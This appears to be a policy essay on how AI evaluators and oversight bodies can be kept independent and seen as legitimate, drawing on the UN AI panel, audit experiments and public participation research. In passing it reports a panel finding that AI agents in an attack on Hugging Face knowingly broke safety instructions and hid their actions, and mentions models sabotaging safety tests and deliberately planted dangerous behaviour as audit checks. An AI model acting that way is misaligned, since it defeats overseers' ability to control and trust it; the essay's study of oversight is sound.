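Before the panel had published anything, Guterres told reporters at the UN that its members were independent of any government, company or institution. One journalist asked how the UN would pay for the panel, given that the resolution called for support "within existing resources" and the organisation was running out of money. Guterres said he was sure he would find funds. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry.

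Tucker and colleagues object that the report did not state the amount or conditions of the support, or how much of it was in kind. The UN requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but the report contained no declarations by individual members. They stress that this "is not evidence of capture", but complain that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

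They also found problems in the panel's method. The panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. It presented a broad consensus and noted that no member endorsed every point, but did not show where the forty members disagreed. It gave most attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of its best-known members.

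The complaints about disclosure are the most convincing, because the panel could answer them by publishing documents. The complaint about priorities is harder to assess, because even an independent panel might decide that catastrophic risk deserved the most attention, and critics who care more about present harms would still suspect bias. Tucker and colleagues say they don't doubt the members' integrity and ask only that the panel explain how it ranked its topics, which seems reasonable. They disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. If that tie had any effect, it probably made their criticism milder.

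No set of declarations would satisfy everyone. When the Assembly appointed the members, Euronews (2026) reported the objection that the panel was an "overreach of the UN's mandate". Someone who thinks the UN should not assess AI will not change their mind because a member sold some shares.

### Conflicts and associations

Some ties are plain conflicts of interest. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists among the members Joelle Barral, a senior director of Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Their employers build or sell the technology that the panel assesses, which is a conflict whether or not it affects them. Their jobs also contradict Guterres's description of the members as independent of any company. The EU's rule that panel experts be independent of every AI provider would presumably exclude them both.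 A global panel may want people who know how large developers work, and two members out of forty can't decide much alone. They could also stay out of discussions about their employers' products, if the panel had a published rule requiring it.

Other ties are associations, which could allow influence but do not by themselves give a member a stake in a particular finding. The UN's *Panel Members* records that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. A finding that today's training methods are dangerous would support the case for LawZero's work. It would also match what Bengio has long believed, and scientists are entitled to have beliefs. The Omidyar Network Fund's money is an even looser association, since nobody has identified a company that the fund wanted the panel to favour.

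Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, made the most serious public accusation in September. He reported that the panel had "close ties to donors" who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. That phrase could describe a donor who holds shares in a developer and pays a panel member's salary, which would be a real concern, or one who once gave money to a developer's charity and later to a member's university, which would be a much smaller one. Organisations also use the word "conflicts", which the headline attributes to the UN, for any interest that a member has to disclose as well as for one that should have kept the member out of a decision. The UN could therefore acknowledge conflicts without admitting that they influenced the report.

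The panel's conduct is some evidence against industry capture. On 21 September, four days before Ahmed's article, it released a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A body that served OpenAI would be very unlikely to have published these findings while world leaders were meeting in New York. The panel also separated what the incident had shown from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

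It is weaker evidence against an ideological leaning. The findings suit people who already feared that AI would escape human control, and they embarrassed a Google competitor. A better test would be a case where the evidence reassured the panel about a risk its leading members have warned of, or where the panel criticised Google as sharply as it criticised OpenAI.

People who don't follow the UN closely may also confuse the panel with other UN bodies that work on AI. In July 2026, as the panel's report came out, Common Dreams described a new AI for Good Global Commission, convened by the UN and its telecommunications agency. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and the members include Amazon's chief executive. The commission has no part in the panel's findings, but its technology executives could still reduce trust in the panel's scientists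 somewhat if the public forms one general impression of the UN, as European citizens seem to do of their courts.

The IPCC's recent trouble suggests that the AI panel would be wise to publish its members' declarations of interest. The climate panel's authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, which in March 2026 reported no conflicts among those writing the next assessment. The National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* reports that a Guardian investigation then identified 20 cases of strong concern. One lead author of the chapter on energy systems works for Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, but the IPCC listed him under his honorary post at Imperial College London. The committee may have had good reasons for clearing him, but outsiders had no way to see them.

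## Which rules protect both real and perceived independence?

If the IPCC published its authors' declarations, outsiders could judge their conflicts of interest, but the conflicts would remain. Other rules are meant to remove conflicts by changing who pays an overseer, who appoints it or what it may publish. Economists have tested several of these rules on auditors of factories and town halls.

### Paying pollution auditors from a common pool

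The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit from a certified private firm, which the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

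The researchers and the state's pollution regulator included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They kept 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
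- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% exceeded it when the measurements were repeated. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting audit firms that were more honest.

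About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too uncertain to rule out chance. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the overall estimate depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and capping these lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

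Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the regulator nor the plant chooses the auditor.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so nobody can tell how much the pooled payment achieved on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeat measurements would help less if plants could still hire the most lenient firm. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise its timing.

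The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two competent teams may disagree about what a model can do because one is better at bringing out its abilities. The experiment measured honesty and pollution, but not whether the public trusted the audits.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Siegel-Singh compares AI audits with bond ratings, where the same conflict arose in a much larger market. Before the financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess mortgage-backed securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that could not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many top-rated securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

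The collapse alone does not prove that the fees caused the bad ratings, since an honest agency could also have misjudged the housing market. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence. Strobl and Xia compared how two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors, rated the same companies. The two disagreed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both fit the pattern in Gujarat.

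In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies under which issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but it could still choose a different agency next time. An AI developer that pays in advance and picks its own evaluator can also switch evaluators after a bad result.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

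Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would take both payment and choice away from developers. It would work as follows:

1. A law makes developers pay a fee in advance, based on how much work their systems are likely to need. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits within the body that designates IVOs but has separate governance, in which neither developers nor IVOs take part.
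3. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms, compares the bids on competence and security, and then on cost. Where several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition. A developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick a replacement.
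4. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
5. The designating body reviews a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. It can make the IVO redo an analysis at its own expense, stop giving it new work or revoke its designation.

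The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, inspired the fee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later amendments, companies and broker-dealers must pay the board an "accounting support fee" or face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees the board's budget. This levy funds the inspection of auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. It is therefore a good precedent for making an industry fund its overseer, but Gujarat is a better precedent for taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

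The proposal uses a committee where Gujarat used a lottery. A committee can match an education specialist to an AI tutor, but developers and IVOs can lobby it. As a compromise, the committee could decide which IVOs are qualified and then draw one by lot in public. Outsiders could easily understand a draw, whereas they would have to trust the committee's reasons for a choice.

Suppose a country uses the levy to fund an Inspectorate that audits only three frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. They pay £15 million, £10 million and £5 million a year in advance, which covers its £30 million budget. If Birch failed an audit, it would still have to pay. But if Alder moved abroad, the Inspectorate would lose half its income. The PCAOB is far less exposed to the loss of one company. The Inspectorate would need a large reserve or a promise that the state would cover a shortfall, and that promise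 would bring back some dependence on ministers.

### Appointment and removal

Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who checked their town's accounts. A 2011 reform replaced this choice with a random draw but did not change who pays the auditors. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns that had not.

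The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The improvement was larger in towns whose last chosen auditor was still in a first term and eligible for a second, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors more lenient. A larger surplus does not necessarily mean a better-run town, but it was what the national government had asked auditors to encourage.

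In 2019, large Italian cities won back the power to have politicians appoint the heads of their audit committees. AI developers might likewise lobby to regain the power to choose their evaluators, especially if losing it had led to stricter reports.

The Inspectorate could give its director a single seven-year term, with no possibility of reappointment. An outside panel would choose the director, and a minister could dismiss them only for misconduct, with published reasons that a court could review. The same protection would have to cover whoever approves the budget, a point on which the Oversight Board's trust is weak. The drawback of a single term is that the Inspectorate would lose a good director after seven years and might have to keep a mediocre one until then. American federal law now rules out much of this protection, but a state or another country could still adopt it.

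### Shares, side work and job moves

Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators stand aside if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the company under evaluation. This rule is too narrow when there are three rival developers, because an inspector with shares in Alder could profit from failing Birch's model. The Inspectorate should keep that inspector away from all three. It could ask new staff to sell their shares, but former employees of a private company may not be able to sell quickly.

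They would also stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stops company auditors from selling some other services to their clients. Without this rule, an evaluator could accept a small fee for a test in the hope of a large consulting contract.

Evidence on job moves is mixed. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts who left to work for a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they moved, but found no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings. deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC trial lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies against the SEC had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill. The prospect of an industry job may therefore make overseers stricter, but it is more dangerous when the job would be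 at the company they are reviewing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between industry and audit. The Inspectorate could make its staff wait 18 months before joining a developer they had audited, and pay part of their salary during that time. It could let them move sooner to a university or an AI company it does not oversee. New staff who came from Birch could work on Alder at first, provided they had no Birch shares. The rule should also require anyone who starts job talks with a developer to leave that developer's audit the same day.

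### Guaranteed access

An evaluator with a legal right to see evidence has less reason to worry that a developer will refuse it access in the future. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators list the information they need before testing begins, and that the designating body check that the request is proportionate. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The proposal borrows from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers must show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate.

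A right of access also has to cover companies further up the supply chain. When Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data on an automated system, the agency depended on the outside firm that had developed the system, and it failed to supply complete and timely data. A hospital that buys a model from Birch could have the same problem, so the law would have to give the Inspectorate access to Birch's records as well as the hospital's.

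Evaluators should also be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Suppose Cedar refuses to hand over its monitoring records, and the Inspectorate finds no faults in the evidence it does receive. If the Inspectorate could only pass or fail the model, it might pass the model, and Cedar would have gained by withholding the records. If the Inspectorate could instead report that it had too little evidence, Cedar would not get a pass, and readers would know why.

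### Publication and redactions

A right to publish does little to protect independence if the developer decides what to remove. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors through a structured process but not influence the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. They would send the full findings to the developer and the designating body, and publish a statement of each evaluation's result, scope and limits, along with anonymous trends across evaluations. This would protect secrets well, but readers could learn less than they do now from METR's published assessments.

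The Inspectorate could publish its whole report apart from narrow, marked redactions. Suppose Birch requests 20 redactions. Twelve cover security weaknesses, five cover trade secrets and three cover managers ignoring a warning. A reviewer outside both organisations accepts the first 17 and rejects the last three, because embarrassment is not a valid reason. The Inspectorate marks each redaction in the report as security or trade secrets, and releases the security passages once Birch has fixed the weaknesses.

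This rule still requires outsiders to trust the reviewer. Outsiders could do so more easily if the Inspectorate published how many requests each developer made and how many the reviewer rejected. A reviewer who accepted every request for five years would attract suspicion, probably rightly.

### Checking the overseer's own work

Gujarat's repeat visits made it risky for an auditor to invent a reading. If checkers recheck one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of having it rechecked, and an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one rechecked. The Inspectorate may produce only a dozen reports a year, and one false pass could do great harm, so it should have another team repeat the most important tests in every report.

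Because honest teams can disagree about a model, the Inspectorate also needs cases with a known answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, researchers could train a model to behave dangerously in rare circumstances and submit it as an ordinary product. If several teams missed the fault, the method would probably be the problem. It would be much more serious if one team noticed the fault and left it out of the report.

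Someone outside the Inspectorate has to run these checks. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of evaluators, a route for complaints and whistleblowers, peer review and publication of disciplinary outcomes. It also suggests that evaluators' contracts let overseers see client information. This may matter most, because a reviewer who sees only the final report cannot tell what the evaluator left out.

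### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is easier to adopt than any of these rules, but in experiments it has sometimes backfired. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

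Advisers who profited from high estimates gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the estimators knew how the advisers were paid. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off on average. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so after giving fair warning, or because they expected the estimators to discount their advice.

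Later experiments help show when disclosure is likely to work. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but could feel more pressure to follow the advice, partly because they felt obliged to help the adviser. The pressure eased when somebody else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, a disclosure rule led many to avoid one, and their advice improved.

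The experiments were short and involved small sums of money, and professional evaluators have reputations to protect. Readers of an AI audit are also unlikely to feel that they owe the evaluator a favour. But like the coin estimators, they would struggle to know how far to discount a report. If the Inspectorate disclosed only that "one team member has a past relationship with Alder", readers would not know whether to ignore the warning or the whole report.

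Disclosure is most useful for conflicts that people can avoid. Desai recommends disclosing commercial relationships before work begins, which leaves time to replace an evaluator. If the disclosure appears only in the final report, readers can do little except trust the result less.

### What each rule achieves and costs

| Rule | Effect on actual independence | Can an outsider see the effect? | Evidence | Cost |
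|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees and evaluators drawn by lot | Developers cannot reward leniency with money or repeat business | Yes, if the fees and the draw are public | Strong for pollution audits, but only as part of a package (Duflo and colleagues) | A new levy and administrator; sometimes a poorer match between evaluator and task |
| Outside appointment and a single term | The overseer has no reappointment to hope for | Yes, from the law and the list of appointments | Good for Italian town auditors (Vannutelli) | Good leaders have to leave; poor ones are hard to remove |
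| Bans on shares and side work | Evaluators gain nothing from the verdict | Only if someone checks and publishes declarations | Little direct evidence | Fewer people can apply |
| Cooling-off periods | A developer cannot quickly repay a favour with a job | Partly: job moves are visible, job talks are not | Mixed, from credit analysts and SEC lawyers | Some skilled people never apply; salaries during the wait |
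| Guaranteed access | A developer cannot shut out a critic | Hardly, unless the overseer publishes its requests | Cases, but no experiment | More people see secrets; disputes cause delay |
| Publication with narrow redactions | A developer cannot bury a finding | Yes for the text, no for the gaps | Cases, but no experiment | Risk of leaks; an outside reviewer |
| Repeat tests by another team | False reports become risky | Yes, if both results are public | Strong, as part of the Gujarat package | Nearly doubles the cost of the tests repeated |
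| Disclosure alone | None, unless it leads people to avoid conflicts | Yes | Mixed, from laboratory experiments | Can worsen advice and reduce trust in honest evaluators |

The most visible rules are not always the most effective. Guaranteed access could remove one of the strongest pressures on AI evaluators, yet few members of the public would notice it, while disclosure is highly visible but may change little. An overseer on a tight budget should probably start with assignment and repeat tests, which have the best evidence and are fairly easy to explain. As Desai points out, an expensive process could leave small developers without any assessment, so the requirements should depend on the risk.

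### When the two aims conflict

A rule that makes an overseer look more independent can also make it worse at its job. The Inspectorate could refuse to hire anyone who had ever worked for a developer, and the public would understand why. But suppose a team with industry experience notices a serious fault in 80% of the models that have one, and keeps quiet in a tenth of those cases to protect former colleagues, so it reports the fault in 72% of faulty models. If a team without this experience notices the fault in only 60% but always reports it, the ban would let more faulty models through.

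With these invented numbers, the ban would be worthwhile only if the experienced team kept quiet about more than a quarter of the faults it noticed. A suspicious public might think it kept quiet about 40% of them. People would then expect it to report only 48% of all faults, and would support a ban that made them less safe. Nobody has measured the real figures for AI evaluators.

The Italian reform partly supports both sides. In small towns, most of the improvement came from auditors who were new to municipal work but had as much private-sector accounting experience as the others. But according to the paper's abstract on the publisher's website, the effects also grew with auditors' expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible "bias-information trade-off". The Inspectorate could mix its teams so that former developer staff look for problems, but colleagues from other backgrounds make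 the final decisions about those staff members' old employers.

Confidential access creates a similar conflict. An inspector with a desk and a staff badge at Cedar will learn more than one who tests the model from outside, but the arrangement may look too friendly to a journalist. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects Cedar, but even the inspectors' own colleagues cannot fully check their work.

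The Inspectorate can reveal how an inspection went without revealing what it found. It might report that the team spent 11 weeks at Cedar and made 140 requests for information. Cedar met 131 of them, an arbitrator ordered it to meet six more, and the arbitrator accepted its objections to the other three. These numbers contain no trade secrets, and outsiders could tell from a sudden rise in refusals that something had changed.

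Long placements help inspectors understand a company, but also give them time to befriend its staff. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were still common, so rotation does not make up for letting a company choose its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen recommended mandatory rotation of American companies' auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Distance may also help, since the improvement in Italy came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

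The Inspectorate could stagger its rotation. If nine inspectors work at each developer and three of them leave every year, two-thirds of each team will always know the company's systems, and nobody will stay longer than three years. An inspector could work at all three developers in nine years. The developers would reasonably worry that inspectors might carry secrets to rivals, so the Inspectorate would have to enforce confidentiality strictly.

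### Measuring perceived independence without managing an image

An overseer needs to know what people believe about it, but a target for public trust would tempt it to avoid unpopular verdicts. The Inspectorate should therefore have an outside research group survey the public. The group would decide the questions before each survey and publish every result. No manager's bonus would depend on the score, and the communications department would see the results only when the public did.

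The survey could split its sample, like the poll suggested earlier, to test whether people can tell an independent body from a captured one. Half the respondents would read an accurate description of the Inspectorate, and the other half would read that developers choose their own inspectors. Suppose 62% trust the first body and 58% trust the second. The four-point gap would suggest that the Inspectorate's reputation had little to do with its rules, even though most respondents trusted it. If a clearer explanation lowered the figures to 60% and 35%, that would be an improvement, despite the slight fall in trust in the Inspectorate.

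The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably. They should also survey the developers' engineers, outside researchers and people who have made complaints, and report each group's answers separately. If the public trusted the Inspectorate but most engineers said that it softened its reports, an investigation would be more useful than a better website.

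Repeating the survey after important verdicts would show whether trust depended on the result. If Birch failed an audit, a fall in trust among Birch's supporters would be normal, but a fall among people on both sides, or among those who knew most about the audit, would be more worrying.

The Inspectorate could decide in advance how to respond to distrust. If people distrusted it because of a real weakness, such as a director who had worked for Alder, it would change the relevant rule or remove the director from Alder's audits. If they wrongly believed Alder could withhold its fee, it would publish the payment records. If they knew the facts and still disagreed with its approach, it would record the disagreement and carry on. An outside reviewer could check each year that the Inspectorate had corrected both its real weaknesses and its public explanations.

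## Why do expert bodies seem elitist, and what helps?

An oversight body could refuse developers' money, publish nearly everything and let rivals recheck its work, and still seem elitist. For example, a nine-member panel might check the AI system a country uses to decide disability benefit claims. Its members own no shares in AI companies, have never worked for the developer and serve fixed terms that no minister can cut short. But all nine are computer scientists, most of them from the same three universities, and none has ever claimed the benefit. They accept written comments for two weeks, publish a 240-page report and conclude that the system is accurate enough to use.

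Claimants could complain that an expert body's members come from one narrow circle, that the people affected had no say, and that outsiders could neither follow the report nor use the procedure. All three complaints can be true of a body with no financial conflicts, so a register of interests would not reveal these problems. They also need different remedies. Experts from nine disciplines might still ignore claimants, and a claimant with a seat on the panel might not understand much of the discussion.

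Consulting the people affected by an AI system may help experts find errors as well as show respect. Suppose a system decides 200,000 claims a year and gets 3% of them, or 6,000, wrong. Half of the errors fall on people whose conditions come and go, although they make only a tenth of the claims. Their error rate is 15%, while everyone else's is about 1.7%. Experts who looked only at the average would approve the system. Someone with multiple sclerosis might have told them at the start to check the error rate separately for people whose conditions come and go.

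Calling a panel elitist doesn't prove that its verdict is wrong. If the panel had ruled against the system, the developer could have made the same complaints about the same nine people.

### One school of thought

Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) criticise the narrow circle around frontier AI in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise the argument, many current evaluators have "much cultural or social entanglement" with the employees of frontier companies. The two groups share professional and social networks, and "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. This could lead to an ideological "monoculture", in which nobody examines the usual methods and findings closely.

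It is easy to underestimate how much a shared outlook weakens oversight. Suppose five evaluators each miss 20% of the faults in AI systems. If their misses are unrelated, all five will overlook only one fault in 3,125. But if half of each evaluator's misses are faults that nobody in the field thinks to look for, all five will overlook about one in ten. A developer could truthfully advertise five independent assessments, even though the last four did nothing to help find the faults that nobody looks for.

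Some evidence suggests that AI safety experts form a narrow circle. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built a "parallel universe" in which young people can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field's "ideological island". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, explains that people who expect a sudden leap in AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Self-publication lets them study a model while people are still using it, but fewer researchers from other fields review the work before it influences anyone.

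A shared outlook can influence which risks evaluators examine as well as what they conclude. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper Bogen co-wrote notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so three thousand wrongly decided benefit claims would not count. A high threshold makes sense for blocking a model altogether, and other laws may protect the claimants. But the threshold becomes a problem if evaluators learn to treat harms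 below it as someone else's job and nobody else has the access needed to evaluate them.

Experts may also agree because the evidence convinced them. Doctors share the view that smoking causes cancer, and adding someone who denied it would not improve a medical panel. The case for more variety is stronger where the evidence is thin, as it is for many predictions about AI. One way to test a consensus is to see whether people outside the network reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Tucker and colleagues, in their criticism of the UN's scientific panel, argue that a body's independence also depends partly on whose evidence it admits and how it weighs the source of that evidence.

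### The pool is small, but how small?

Defenders of the current evaluators can reply that few people outside the developers have the experience the work requires. Kalkar and colleagues, who agree with much of the criticism, accept that the pool is small. They report that respondents in a Virginia study of IVOs rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. A rule against hiring from this small pool of experts could therefore give an overseer more varied members who find fewer faults.

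The reply is convincing for some jobs. Testing whether a model would sabotage its own safety tests requires someone who understands how models behave in training. But the disability panel also needed a statistician who works on small groups, a welfare lawyer and somebody who knows the conditions in question, and such people are not scarce. Kalkar and colleagues want teams that can interview people, analyse risks and draw on local knowledge. One of them, Gabriella Waters, recommends that the teams who try to make a system fail include disability advocates and people with disabilities, and that they test it in homes and workplaces. She and her co-authors do this kind of evaluation for a living, which may influence how much of it they think is needed, but it would have found the fault in the benefits system.

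The pool of evaluators is also small partly because developers control who can enter it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier research to describe how researchers who probe a model without permission can lose their accounts or face legal threats. It cites Reuel and colleagues, who found that people and organisations from the Global South (the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) rarely appear as evaluators of AI's social effects. Evaluation frameworks also tend to overlook these countries. A researcher in Nairobi who never gets access can't build the track record she needs to qualify for it. Legal protection for good-faith research would help her more than a diversity target at an evaluation organisation in Berkeley.

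People often change jobs within the expert circle without coming to share its views. Bogen studied bias in Facebook's advertising for a campaign group, then led work on responsible AI at Meta, and now criticises the companies' proposals. Kalkar and colleagues argue that neutral evaluators can have values and opinions about AI, as long as these do not determine the findings in advance. A sceptic and an enthusiast could work on the same evaluation and each write down beforehand which result would count against their view. They could keep their opinions but would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

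### Why should affected people have a say?

A better mix of experts might have spotted the fault in the benefits system without consulting any claimants. If so, some philosophers would see no remaining problem. Holm, for example, argues that the legitimacy of an algorithm for making referrals depends entirely on its accuracy and fairness. On this view, claimants should have a say only if their input improves the results.

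Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that a procedure should also treat people as equals, whatever the outcome. Research on courts suggests that litigants take respectful treatment as a sign of their standing in the community. In these studies, "voice" and "benevolence" matter most. Voice is the chance to be heard during or after a procedure. Benevolence means that the decision-maker is willing to consider a person's needs and makes this clear to them. If the disability panel heard claimants but visibly paid no attention, it would provide voice without benevolence.

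In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), described by Wielinga and Buijsman, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it fairer, even though many understood the explanation. They did think it fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation. Yet 80% of the groups kept the division it recommended. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the chance to be heard may have mattered in itself, or that participants may have discovered that no other division was better. The experiment suggests that people would trust an overseer more if they could test its conclusions than if they only read explanations of them.

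The argument is easiest to apply when a system makes decisions about identifiable people. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, which may affect almost everyone in ways nobody can list before its release. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that who counts as "the public" keeps changing as people find new uses for such a model. An overseer might consult teachers, for example, and find months later that the heaviest users are lonely teenagers, a group the teachers may know nothing about.

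### Rules of entry

A 240-page report can deter outsiders, but deadlines and hearing times may exclude them before they get as far as reading it. A two-week deadline suits a company with a legal department, and a hearing at eleven on a Tuesday suits people whose employers pay them to attend. Cohen and Suzor add that formal discussions tend to reward a calm, reasoned and impersonal style. A claimant who angrily describes what happened to her may therefore seem to have contributed less than a lobbyist with slides. Organisers may also take silence for consent when some people have stayed away on purpose.

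Timing can also exclude people. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners indicating that commercial laboratories mostly held narrow, quick consultations and seldom involved the public in deciding what problem a product should solve. By the time outsiders could comment, only details remained open. The disability panel would repeat this mistake if it chose the tests first and then asked claimants to comment on its draft findings.

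Abiri argues that people need to recognise the form of a decision as well as understand its words. Societies differ in the form they expect public reasons to take, such as a court judgment, a parliamentary inquiry or a ruling from a trusted scientific institute. People in a country used to ombudsmen might accept a short ombudsman-style decision about an AI system but ignore a technical scorecard with the same content. This seems plausible, but Abiri's argument is theoretical and does not test which forms work where.

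### Would people prefer a jury?

One possible answer to these complaints is to replace the experts with ordinary people. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans to judge hypothetical bodies that decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. Some were juries of experts, some were juries of laypeople such as social media users, and others were not juries, such as an algorithm. The researchers also randomly varied the size of the juries, the qualifications their members needed, and whether members discussed the content before deciding.

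Overall, participants considered expert juries more legitimate than lay juries or an algorithm, which agrees with the smaller experiment by Pan and colleagues. But lay juries seemed more legitimate when they were larger, when they represented the national population or balanced the political parties, when each juror had to have relevant knowledge, and when jurors talked to one another. Participants considered a lay jury with the best combination of features about as legitimate as an expert panel.

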